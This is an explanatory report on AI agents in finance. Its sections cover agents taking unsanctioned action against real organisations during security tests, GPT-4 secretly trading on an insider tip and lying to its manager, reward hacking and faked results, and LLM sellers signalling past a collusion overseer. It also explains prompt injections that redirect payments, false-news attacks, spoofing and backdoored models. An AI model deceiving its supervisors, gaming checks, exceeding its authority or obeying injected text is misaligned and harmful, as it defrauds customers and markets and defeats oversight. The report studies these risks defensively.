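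The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access, so accidental access cannot explain what happened there. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The model was again Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

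Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, though the decision could slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Officially, the Commission has only requested information. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

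### Breaking a financial rule under pressure

All of these models had instructions to hack something, which a trading agent would not normally have. A 2023 experiment came closer to ordinary financial work. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a fictional firm. The model could look up market information and place simulated trades. Its manager wrote that the firm was struggling and needed better results, and the model's search for good trades went badly. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

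GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it did, it nearly always gave the manager some other reason for the trade, and it usually kept up the lie when the manager asked directly. It broke the rule less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. Explicitly forbidding insider trading also lowered the rate, but not to zero.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and these rates come from one scenario designed to tempt it, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would do this. The experiment does show that a model can break a financial rule it knows about without being told to, and then hide its reasons from the person supervising it.

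There is less evidence from newer models in financial or business tasks. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test and justified it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. As in the 2023 result, the model had a commercial goal and knew the objection to what it was doing. But a single example doesn't show how often this happens, and trading algorithms may learn to keep prices high just by pursuing profit, without reasoning about rules.

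There is more evidence from outside finance that agents excuse their own rule-breaking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that judged their work. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, according to a passage quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents suggest that the summer's break-ins were not isolated accidents, but a count of known incidents doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

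### What cheating rates measure

In December, the security company Gray Swan published how often AI models reward hack, meaning they get a good score without doing the task properly. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

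Even the low rates matter if an agent has many chances to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents get such chances many times a day. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances a day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days. A bank's agent might cheat by marking money-laundering alerts as reviewed without reading them. This could let a criminal's payments through, even though the agent would not be attacking anyone.

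However, these rates do not measure theft or market manipulation. An agent that fakes a test result might not be willing to take a customer's money or deceive other traders. And an agent that trades on an inside tip could get a perfect score on a test that checks only for faked work, because it actually earns the profit it was asked for. To estimate the risk of financial crime, a bank would need tests in which an agent can do the job well by breaking the law.

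### Bad tests, or a warning about profit targets?

One explanation for the summer's incidents is that the companies designed their tests badly and the models pursued their tasks too single-mindedly. The models were told to attack, had few safeguards and, in many cases, had no legitimate way to succeed. Changing such conditions greatly reduced attacks. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

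If this explanation is right, a bank's agent with achievable goals, clear limits and ordinary safeguards should almost never attack another firm. The remaining failures should occur mostly when tasks are impossible or permissions are vague, and they should become rarer as developers fix their tests and training.

The more worrying explanation is that an agent under pressure to reach a target will break rules when that works better than following them. If so, misconduct should increase as honest profits become harder to make, continue even when the agent recognises the rule, and appear in real use as well as in tests. The 2023 experiment and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents both fit these predictions, and most of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were going beyond what was allowed.

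Profit targets could make the problem worse, because there is always more money to make and a trader can rarely prove that a target is impossible. Training could also reinforce misconduct. OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. If a bank rewarded an agent for profit during training and didn't notice that some of the profit came from illegal trades, it could teach the agent to make more of them.

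The test conditions probably explain much of how far the models went, but the tendency to overreach does not seem to depend entirely on them. The models had no goals of their own, but that is not very reassuring, since an agent that single-mindedly pursues its employer's profit could still do a lot of harm. An agent seems less likely to break into another bank unprompted than to trade on inside information or skip checks, because it can do either of those with the access it already has.

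A more direct test would give current agents a simulated trading account, their normal safeguards, a clear ban on insider trading and a profit target that gradually gets harder. If rule-breaking stayed near zero, better test design and clear limits might be enough. If it rose as the target got harder, a bank could not solve the problem just by keeping its agents off the open internet.

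## Can one AI mislead another that handles money?

Breaking into a financial firm's computers takes skill, even with AI's help, so it can be easier to corrupt the information its software uses. Trading and payment systems take in a lot of material from outsiders, including other traders' orders, news stories, product descriptions and records of past payments. In experiments, false material of this kind has often changed AI agents' decisions. In May 2026, an attacker used a post on X to take cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 from a wallet tied to an AI chatbot. Banks have safeguards that could have stopped that theft, but some of these safeguards protect less than they appear to.

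### Deceptive orders

Many trading programs compare the waiting orders to buy and to sell, because a surplus of buyers often comes before a price rise. A simple measure is:

imbalance = (bids − asks) / (bids + asks)

Here "bids" is the number of shares traders are waiting to buy, and "asks" is the number they are waiting to sell. The measure runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers.

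With 500 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0 and the program does nothing. A spoofer then adds false bids for 1,500 shares, which raises the imbalance to (2,000 − 500) / (2,000 + 500) = 0.6. If the program buys whenever the imbalance passes 0.5, it starts buying and pushes up the price. The spoofer sells to it, then cancels the false bids.

The spoofer needs only a trading account and enough capital to back the orders. The spoofer's main risk is that someone trades against the false bids before the spoofer can cancel them. Earlier research cited in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) found that spoofers place these orders deep in the order book, at prices where a trade is less likely.

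A false bid looks like any other bid, but the cancellations form a pattern. Suppose the spoofer repeats the trick 40 times in a day, placing false bids for a total of 60,000 shares. If 600 of those shares trade by accident, the spoofer cancels 99%. The spoofer also offers 4,000 shares for sale and sells 3,600, cancelling only 10%. A 99% cancellation rate is weak evidence by itself, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change. But they tend to cancel at similar rates on both sides, while the spoofer cancels far more bids than offers and does so just after each sale. A spoofer who also runs the trick in reverse, with false offers, can even out the daily totals, so investigators need to compare the two sides around each trade.

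An exchange can run this check because it knows which account placed each order. A trading program usually can't, because the orders it sees are anonymous, but it can give less weight to orders that are likely to disappear. If nine out of ten shares in large new bids normally disappear without trading, the program might count the 1,500 false bids as 150. The imbalance is then (650 − 500) / (650 + 500), or 0.13, which is too low to trigger a purchase. But the program also reacts less to genuine large buyers. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which tests controls on autonomous trading agents, includes caps with a similar aim, which limit how much visible orders can move prices.

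An attacker who could alter market data before it reached a trading program could mislead the program without placing any orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes small changes to the data that could fool price-prediction models, even when the attacker did not know how the models worked. But controlling a live data feed is close to a break-in, and a firm can detect changes by comparing the feed with the same data from another supplier.

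### False news

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of US shares lost an estimated $136 billion, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

Those hackers needed a trusted account, but Wang and Saxena tested a weaker attacker, who can only publish posts that end up in a trading agent's news feed. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It received prices, technical indicators and news for one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena then added an attacker's text and counted how often the decision changed.

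False information changed the trading agent's decision in 62% of runs, while text that tried to override its instructions did so in only 14%. The agent was meant to trade on news, so a false report of a chief executive's arrest could make it sell without breaking any of its rules. That report, and another saying that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks.

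The wording mattered more than the claim. In a smaller test on one stock, the arrest report stopped working when the researchers removed the named source or urgent phrases such as "BREAKING". Real breaking news also has these, so a filter that checks only the text can't block the fakes without blocking genuine reports too. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't change the fake report's effect, though none of them contradicted the false claim.

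Better models were not always harder to mislead. Against a handful of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o. When the researchers inserted false items into the feed as ordinary headlines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 46% of trials and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 72%. All of these models are weaker than today's best. Wang and Saxena argue that small investors will use cheap, fast models anyway, because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. That is plausible for trading on headlines, but a bank that can take an hour over a decision could use a better model and more checks.

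An attacker who changes an agent's decision may also earn little from it. The simulated account held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000, and a false report of good news led the agent to spend about $16,000. But a single false item changed the account's final value by only $30 to $125 on average. To make money, the attacker would have to buy shares before the agent did and sell them afterwards, which Wang and Saxena estimate would earn around $10 per agent. If 1,000 agents read the same post, they would spend $16 million together, and the attacker would make about $10,000. The profit could grow faster than the number of agents if their orders arrived within seconds of each other, but the simulation did not include the agents' effect on prices.

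Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found a similar gap in a system where several LLM agents divide up the work of a trading firm. When they replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones, they got the decision they wanted on about a fifth of the days when the system would otherwise have decided differently. The median successful attack changed the simulated portfolio's value by $0, because the portfolio's position stayed the same. A persistent attack did more damage. Over the first quarter of 2026, one version of the system beat holding the assets by about 12 percentage points without the attack and by almost nothing with it.

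A group of agents can sometimes catch a falsehood that would mislead a single agent, depending on how the group works together. Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents report separately to a coordinator, which passed a summary to the trader. With this setup, attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 75% against a single agent. When the three analysts debated instead, attacks succeeded 74% of the time, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story.

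Na and colleagues tried majority voting among three analysts. With GPT-4.1, voting stopped nearly all false news meant to make the system sell, but false news meant to make it buy still worked 44% of the time. On almost half of the relevant days, at least one analyst that had not been misled already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote completed the majority.

A stronger defence would be to confirm a claim with a source that the attacker can't write to, such as a company's official filing, and keep trades small until then. If the news is true, other traders may already have acted on it by the time the system confirms it.

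### A trading agent that writes its own posts

In those experiments, the researchers planned the deception. Byrd had already tested whether a trading agent would learn on its own to mislead another program, in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (February 2025).

The simulated exchange replayed every Nasdaq order from five days of trading in eight companies' shares and one index fund. About every 30 seconds, an agent trained by reinforcement learning used its holdings and the order book to choose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, and the second set how positive or negative a social media post about the stock would be. Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, wrote the post. The agent wasn't told what either number meant, and its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

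The intended target was a simpler program that traded about once a minute. It used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify a sample of recent posts as positive, neutral or negative, then bought or sold according to the prevailing sentiment. Because it followed a fixed rule, it could not learn to ignore the agent.

The agent earned an average of about $533 per stock per day when it could not post and about $803 when it could. With posting, its profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to use its posts to move other traders in a direction that benefited it.

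The profit figures are weaker evidence than they look. The victim lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so its losses can't directly account for the agent's extra $270. Results also varied widely from day to day. If the trials are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is roughly $200, so luck could explain much of the difference. Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, the agent averaged about $20 in profit when it traded in a later period.

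The mechanism still deserves attention because Byrd found in a 2022 simulation that an agent trained to maximise profit could discover spoofing by itself, a possibility FMSB later described. Firms can prevent accidental manipulation through posts by barring trading agents from publishing anything that other traders might read. That won't stop someone who deliberately builds an agent to manipulate markets this way, so programs that trade on social media posts need the same checks as those that trade on news.

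### Hidden instructions

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker needs to control some text that an LLM will read, such as a product description or a social media post. The LLM receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream, so it may treat that text as an instruction. Developers have struggled to fix this. In August, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that xAI's chatbot Grok was still giving away users' data two months after xAI learned of the attack.

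In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent they had built with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The agent had to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. The researchers hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly went against the customer's request. In another attack, a malicious customer's prompts made the agent reveal someone else's data in two of ten trials.

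The protocol uses digital signatures to prove that the customer approved a purchase and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the signatures can't show whether the agent recommended the right product. The customer still had to approve the basket and the payment, so the ranking attack could lead someone to buy the wrong shoes but couldn't empty their account.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a more dangerous version, one of 33 weaknesses it documents on three live platforms. A fake payment service's description included a "compliance note" telling agents to route payments through a particular account for regulatory audit. Several widely used commercial models followed the note and sent the customer's payment to the attacker, while others, including Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku, refused. The redirected payment had valid signatures and a normal-looking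 audit trail.

These attacks worked much more often than instructions aimed at a trading agent, for which Wang and Saxena found a 14% success rate. One likely reason is that their agent had a narrow job and no tools, while a shopping agent has to rely on sellers' descriptions. Na and colleagues found that instructions hidden in a tenth of social media posts worked in 24% to 30% of attempts, slightly more often than false news did. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures of success, so it isn't clear whether false facts or hidden instructions are generally more dangerous to traders.

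Attackers do much better if they can tamper with the system from inside. In the system that Na and colleagues tested, a risk-manager agent had the final say, and attacks that added an instruction to its input succeeded at least 95% of the time. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to one component could push trading agents into extremely concentrated positions and large losses. An outsider would normally have to break in to carry out either attack, but both are a good reason not to make an LLM the final check on another LLM. Ordinary software can enforce a list of approved recipients or a maximum amount regardless of the text in a product description.

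### What AI agents with wallets have lost

The clearest theft of this kind involved Bankr, which carries out cryptocurrency transactions on written request. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that allowed it to make transfers. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker then reportedly posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text was an order to Bankr's bot, which sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

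BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a post in which Bankr's team said that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but that a rewrite had dropped the block. The attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group of DRB holders said the attacker offered to do so only after the community had obtained his personal details.

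Other well-known losses are weaker evidence about misleading inputs. In March 2025, a crypto commentary bot called AIXBT sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000, after two malicious prompts. But the attacker had broken into the bot's control dashboard, and the bot's developer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*.

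In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger $4 but instead sent its entire holding of one token. SolanaFloor put the holding at about $441,000 on paper, though the recipient sold it for about $40,000. The agent's developer blamed the error on a crash that had erased the agent's memory.

A person, not an AI agent, suffered the largest of these losses. In June 2026, a user asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token and followed a link in its answer to a fake site. The user then approved unlimited spending from their wallet and lost about $2.1 million, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). A human approved the transaction, but relied on the same false information as the AI.

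### Tampered training data

An attacker can also corrupt the examples a model learns from. Suppose a bank's fraud model was trained on 200 payments of a certain size to newly opened accounts, 20 of which were fraudulent. The model estimates a 10% risk of fraud for such payments, and the bank questions anything above 5%. A criminal group then makes 800 similar payments between its own accounts and never reports any of them as fraud. After the model is retrained on all 1,000 payments, its estimate falls to 2%, and the group can use the same pattern to steal without the bank questioning the payments.

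Real fraud models use many more features, so the group would need more payments and would have to guess which features matter. It would also need many accounts that the bank considers genuine, and would have to wait for the bank to retrain the model. When it retrains, the bank can give less weight to data from new or linked accounts. Before replacing the old model, it can test both versions on a set of confirmed frauds that outsiders can't influence. If the new model misses frauds that the old one caught, something in the recent data may be wrong.

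A bank has less control over a model it buys than over one it builds. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) warn in *The Agentic Regulator* that attackers can plant hidden triggers in bought models. A trigger is a word or pattern that makes the model misbehave, but the model otherwise passes every test. Testing the model therefore protects the bank less than knowing where the model and its training data came from.

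There is very little public evidence of such attacks on financial firms. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* asserts that several Western institutions detected signs of "poisoning" attacks in March 2025, but it does not name them and says the details are confidential. It also describes altered data inputs and market signals, which may have misled deployed models without affecting their training.

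### What would change at a bank

According to CryptoSlate, a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or human confirmation would have changed the outcome of the Bankr theft. Robinhood has spending limits for agents, and Coinbase lets customers cap the size of an agent's trades, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*.

A spending limit works even when an attacker has completely misled the agent. If a bank lets an agent send at most £1,000 per payment and £5,000 per day, the attacker can take no more than £5,000 a day from that agent. But the limit doesn't stop the attacker from returning every day or misleading hundreds of agents at once. Wang and Saxena's trading agent never exceeded its $20,000 of buying power, but false news still determined how it used about 80% of that.

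Cautious trading rules have similar gaps. In one test, a conservative setting reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70% to 28%. It gave complete protection on stocks the agent had planned to leave alone, but almost none on stocks it was about to buy.

A second approval helps only if the approver checks something the attacker didn't write. In the attack with the false compliance note, an employee who looked at the signatures and the audit trail would have seen nothing wrong, but comparing the recipient's account number with the one already on file would have exposed the fraud. Banks can require that comparison for every new or changed recipient, and software can do it without an LLM.

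The same applies to data, so three news feeds that copy one social media account count as a single source. In some of Wang and Saxena's false items, the attacker claimed that several sources had independently reached the same conclusion. These items changed 62% of decisions, even though the attacker had written everything.

These checks take time. A bank can hold a large payment to a supplier for an hour while an employee phones the supplier on a known number, but it can't delay a card payment or a trade on breaking news that long. The experiments therefore apply most directly to small investors' agents that trade quickly on public posts, and least to large bank payments. Professional traders are in between. The trading firms in the FMSB's review did not let LLMs trade directly, which makes hidden instructions less of a threat, but their conventional algorithms may still react to false bids.

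## Can trading algorithms learn to manipulate prices together?

In simulations, trading algorithms can learn to raise their joint profits without exchanging messages or being programmed to cooperate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that algorithms learned to compete less. In a later study by the same three economists, algorithms that plan ahead pushed an asset's price above its true value and sold to trend-following traders. Both studies use small, stable, artificial markets, and it is far from clear that the algorithms would do the same in a real one.

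### How Q-learning works

The first study uses Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for every combination of a situation and an action. The Q-value estimates how much profit the action will bring, both immediately and later. After each trade, the algorithm corrects one entry in the table:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + ρ max Q(s′,a′)]

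Here s is the situation, or state, before the trade, and a is the action, such as an order of a certain size. The reward r is the profit from that trade. The trade leads to a new state, s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now, and α sets how far one new result moves the estimate. Dou and his co-authors call α the forgetting rate because older results lose their influence sooner when α is high.

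Their main experiments use a learning rate of α = 0.01 and a discount factor of ρ = 0.95. Suppose a large order has a Q-value of 100. It earns 8 and leads to a state where the best action has a Q-value of 110. The new result is worth 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5, so the order's Q-value becomes 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 112.5 = 100.125. A single good trade raises the estimate by only 0.125, so large changes build up over many trades.

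The algorithm normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. It also picks actions at random, often early in training and less often later, so that it tries them all. In the main experiments, each order size gets about 1.3 million random trials on average.

### Why traders gain by holding back

Two Q-learning algorithms act as informed traders and are given the asset's end-of-round value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A third group ignores the news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who placed them. Each round has a new asset, comparable to an option about to expire.

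An informed trader profits from the gap between price and value, but each purchase narrows that gap. Suppose the asset is worth £12 more than usual, and every 1,000 units of buying raise the price by £1. If the two traders compete, each does best by buying 4,000 units. The price rises by £8, leaving each trader a profit of £4 per unit, or £16,000. If both bought only 3,000 units, the price would rise by £6 and each would earn £18,000. But either could then cheat by buying 4,500 units, earning £20,250 and leaving the other with £13,500.

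Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, profits of £17,500 each would give (17,500 − 16,000) / (18,000 − 16,000) = 0.75. In a market with little noise, the algorithms averaged roughly this figure over 1,000 simulations. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would not have earned much more.

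### Punishment in quiet markets

When there is little noise, the last price shows roughly how much the informed traders bought. The algorithms see that price and learn to trade cautiously after a normal price and aggressively after an extreme one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. If one trader cheats, the price becomes extreme, so both trade aggressively in the next round and earn less. In the example, two rounds of full competition would cost that trader £2,000 per round, or about £3,700 in total after discounting, which is more than the £2,250 gained by cheating.

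The algorithms learn this behavior by trial and error, not by reasoning. During the random phase, large orders earn more on average, so both algorithms start by trading aggressively. This leads to extreme prices and poor profits, and the Q-values for extreme prices fall. The Q-value of placing a large order after a normal price then falls too, because the order leads to an extreme price. Eventually it drops below the Q-value of a small order, which has hardly changed since the random phase. Both algorithms switch to small orders, earn more and keep placing them. After an extreme price, large orders still have the highest Q-value, which produces the punishment.

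Two tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more for a single round. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the second, the researchers hid the last price from the algorithms, and Δ fell to zero.

The algorithms also punish when nobody has cheated. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of an informed trader's usual order did not change how the algorithms traded next, but orders of 2.5% and 15% both set off aggressive trading, to a similar degree. An algorithm that reacts this way cannot distinguish a rival's cheating from an unusually large purchase by a pension fund.

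### Shared mistakes in noisy markets

When noise traders dominate, an algorithm can infer almost nothing from the last price about what the other informed trader did, so the algorithms cannot learn to punish each other. They still earn profits well above the competitive level, because both learn badly in the same way.

The large order from before now has a Q-value of 100.125. Suppose a small order has a Q-value of 99.5. A wave of noise buying pushes up the price, and the large order loses 92 instead of earning 8. Its Q-value falls to about 99.25, so the algorithm switches to small orders. The loss was bad luck, but the algorithm can now correct the estimate only by trying the large order at random, and random trials are becoming rarer. A lucky gain distorts an estimate for less time, because the algorithm repeats the action and corrects the estimate.

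Profits from large orders are more volatile, so the algorithms are more likely to drop these orders by mistake. Both then trade too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers. When they forced one algorithm to trade more in a noisy market, the other did not respond. Δ was high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between.

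It is debatable whether the noisy case should count as collusion. Dou and his co-authors define an outcome as collusive when profits are above the competitive level and a trader could gain for a while at the others' expense by deviating. Two algorithms that make the same mistake meet this definition, but neither is reacting to the other, so the case is closer to herding. The two cases would also need different remedies. Making the algorithms forget more slowly removed most of the extra profit in the noisy market, while price triggers persisted across a wide range of settings in the quiet one.

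### Pushing a price past its value

The algorithms in the first study hold back from trading, which leaves other investors with a less liquid market and less accurate prices. The second study is about behavior closer to what most people mean by manipulation. Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the algorithms now have some ability to plan, so they consider how today's trades will affect later prices. The market also includes trend-followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

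Suppose good news raises an asset's value from £100 to £104. The speculators learn this first and buy together at an average price of £103, pushing the price past £104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to £110. The speculators then sell to them at an average of £107, and the price falls back to £104. Of the speculators' £4 profit per unit, £1 comes from knowing the news early and £3 comes from the trend-followers, who paid £107 for something worth £104. The figures are illustrative, but the price path has the same shape as the one in Goldstein's summary. The same scheme can work in reverse after bad news.

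*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator would like to sell before the others do. And if one doesn't buy at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little opportunity to punish it. The algorithms overcame both problems with more elaborate price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong and other traders in the model had only a limited ability to bet against the bubble.

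In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) described the final stage as a crash-like reversal. Such a reversal would hurt more people than the collusion in the first study, because anyone who has to trade near the peak gets a bad price, even if they weren't following the trend.

The result may also depend on how the model assumes orders affect prices. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulates one learning institution among 20,000 small investors, 70% of whom follow recent price moves on any given day. The institution can also trade with itself to push up the price. In this simulation, repeated cycles of manipulation occur only if an order four times as large moves the price twice as much. Researchers have often found roughly this relationship in real markets, so the assumption is reasonable, but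 changing that one equation can make the manipulation disappear.

### What happens when the traders are language models

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, an LLM has been trained on text about cartels before its first trade. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), LLMs played five sellers and five buyers of metal. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The agents posted prices over 30 rounds, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid reached a seller's price. In most versions, the sellers could also send each other one message per round. They were instructed to maximise profit, and the instructions did not suggest colluding.

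The table shows the results when GPT-4.1 ran the agents. In two versions, an LLM overseer read the sellers' messages, and in two, the sellers' chief executive sent them a message threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were too low.

| What the sellers faced | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
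| Messages and a threat from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and a threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and their prices became more alike over time. But they earned less in total, which implies they sold fewer lots. Sellers that could not message each other stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. So these LLMs were much worse than the Q-learning algorithms at colluding without communicating. However, Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which LLMs setting shop-style prices kept those prices 30–40% above the competitive level.

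When the overseer was the only pressure on the sellers, they coordinated less overall. If it judged their messages to be highly collusive, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time from then on. Some still sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow that could be read as a suggestion to lower prices. When the chief executive also threatened the sellers, the overseer made almost no difference to the price.

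That last result is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. The chief executive's message said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades, so a seller had a reason to refuse low prices whatever the others did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have kept prices high without colluding. Their choice of $90 as the competitive price is also somewhat arbitrary. It is halfway between cost and value, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand.

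Sellers run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more readily than those run by GPT-4.1 and got an average price of $88.63, compared with $91.44. A mixed group's average price was between the two, and it made the highest total profit, but the margins of error overlap, so the ranking could be due to chance. Each version of the communication experiment ran only ten times, and both models are now far behind the best available.

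LLM traders can also make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), researchers replaced participants that traded randomly with LLMs in a simulated market. For all three families of models, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of LLMs rose. The LLMs acted alike, but they had accurate information, so together they corrected pricing errors. If their information were false, acting alike could do harm, as the experiments with fake news suggest.

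Other simulations include manipulators from the start. *WolfSociety* (2026) studies a market where traders message each other and some traders are designed to be harmful, using tactics modelled on real cases of spoofing, social-media manipulation and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity). Researchers can use this design to study how much damage a group of manipulators can do, but not whether ordinary profit-seeking agents would become manipulators.

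*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) compared three kinds of reinforcement-learning agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The "manipulator" got extra reward for trading often, the "herd-follower" got extra reward for following recent price moves, and the "arbitrageur" was penalized for risk and frequent trading. The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of heavy losses, though these were short. The manipulators had the fewest and longest spells.

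These differences are only in the agents' own returns. The researchers trained each agent separately on past prices, which its orders could not change, so the manipulator could not manipulate anything. They also trained each configuration only once, and in some runs the arbitrageur learned not to trade. The study suggests that different goals may leave different patterns in trading records, which could be useful to a regulator, but it provides no evidence about joint manipulation.

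### Would it work in a real market?

The algorithms in the first Dou, Goldstein and Ji study took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of trading on a US stock exchange. At a thousand rounds per second, 20 million would take less than a trading day, but 50 billion would still take more than eight years.

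A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulator, as the researchers did. One experiment took up to six hours on 400 processor cores. But the firm would have to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave, whereas the algorithms in the study learned to punish by trading against each other. Algorithms trained separately might not recognise each other's punishments. Collusion seems more likely if one supplier sells similar algorithms to several firms, which Dou and colleagues compare to a cartel organised around a common supplier.

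Most of the experiments had two informed traders, and none in the main study had more than nine. In the quiet market, Δ fell as the number of traders grew beyond about four. The study reports that Δ rose with more traders in the noisy market, but its theory predicts a fall, so this finding is hard to interpret. Many share markets have far more than nine well-informed firms, so the results are more relevant to markets where a few firms do most of the trading, such as the market for a particular corporate bond.

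The same traders also stay in the market throughout the main experiments. In a real market, a newcomer who knew the asset's value could buy what the others were not buying. Punishment might not keep the newcomer out, because competitive trading is still profitable. In the £12 example, three competing traders would each earn £9,000.

A trader already in the market could also upset the arrangement by switching to a better algorithm. In the noisy market, this was very profitable as long as the other trader kept a poor one. Dou and colleagues reply that the other trader would then upgrade too, leaving neither with much profit. When the researchers let the algorithms choose their own forgetting rates, the algorithms tended to settle on poor learning together. For this to happen in practice, a firm's engineers would have to leave that choice to the algorithm, and firms normally compete hard to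 have the better algorithm.

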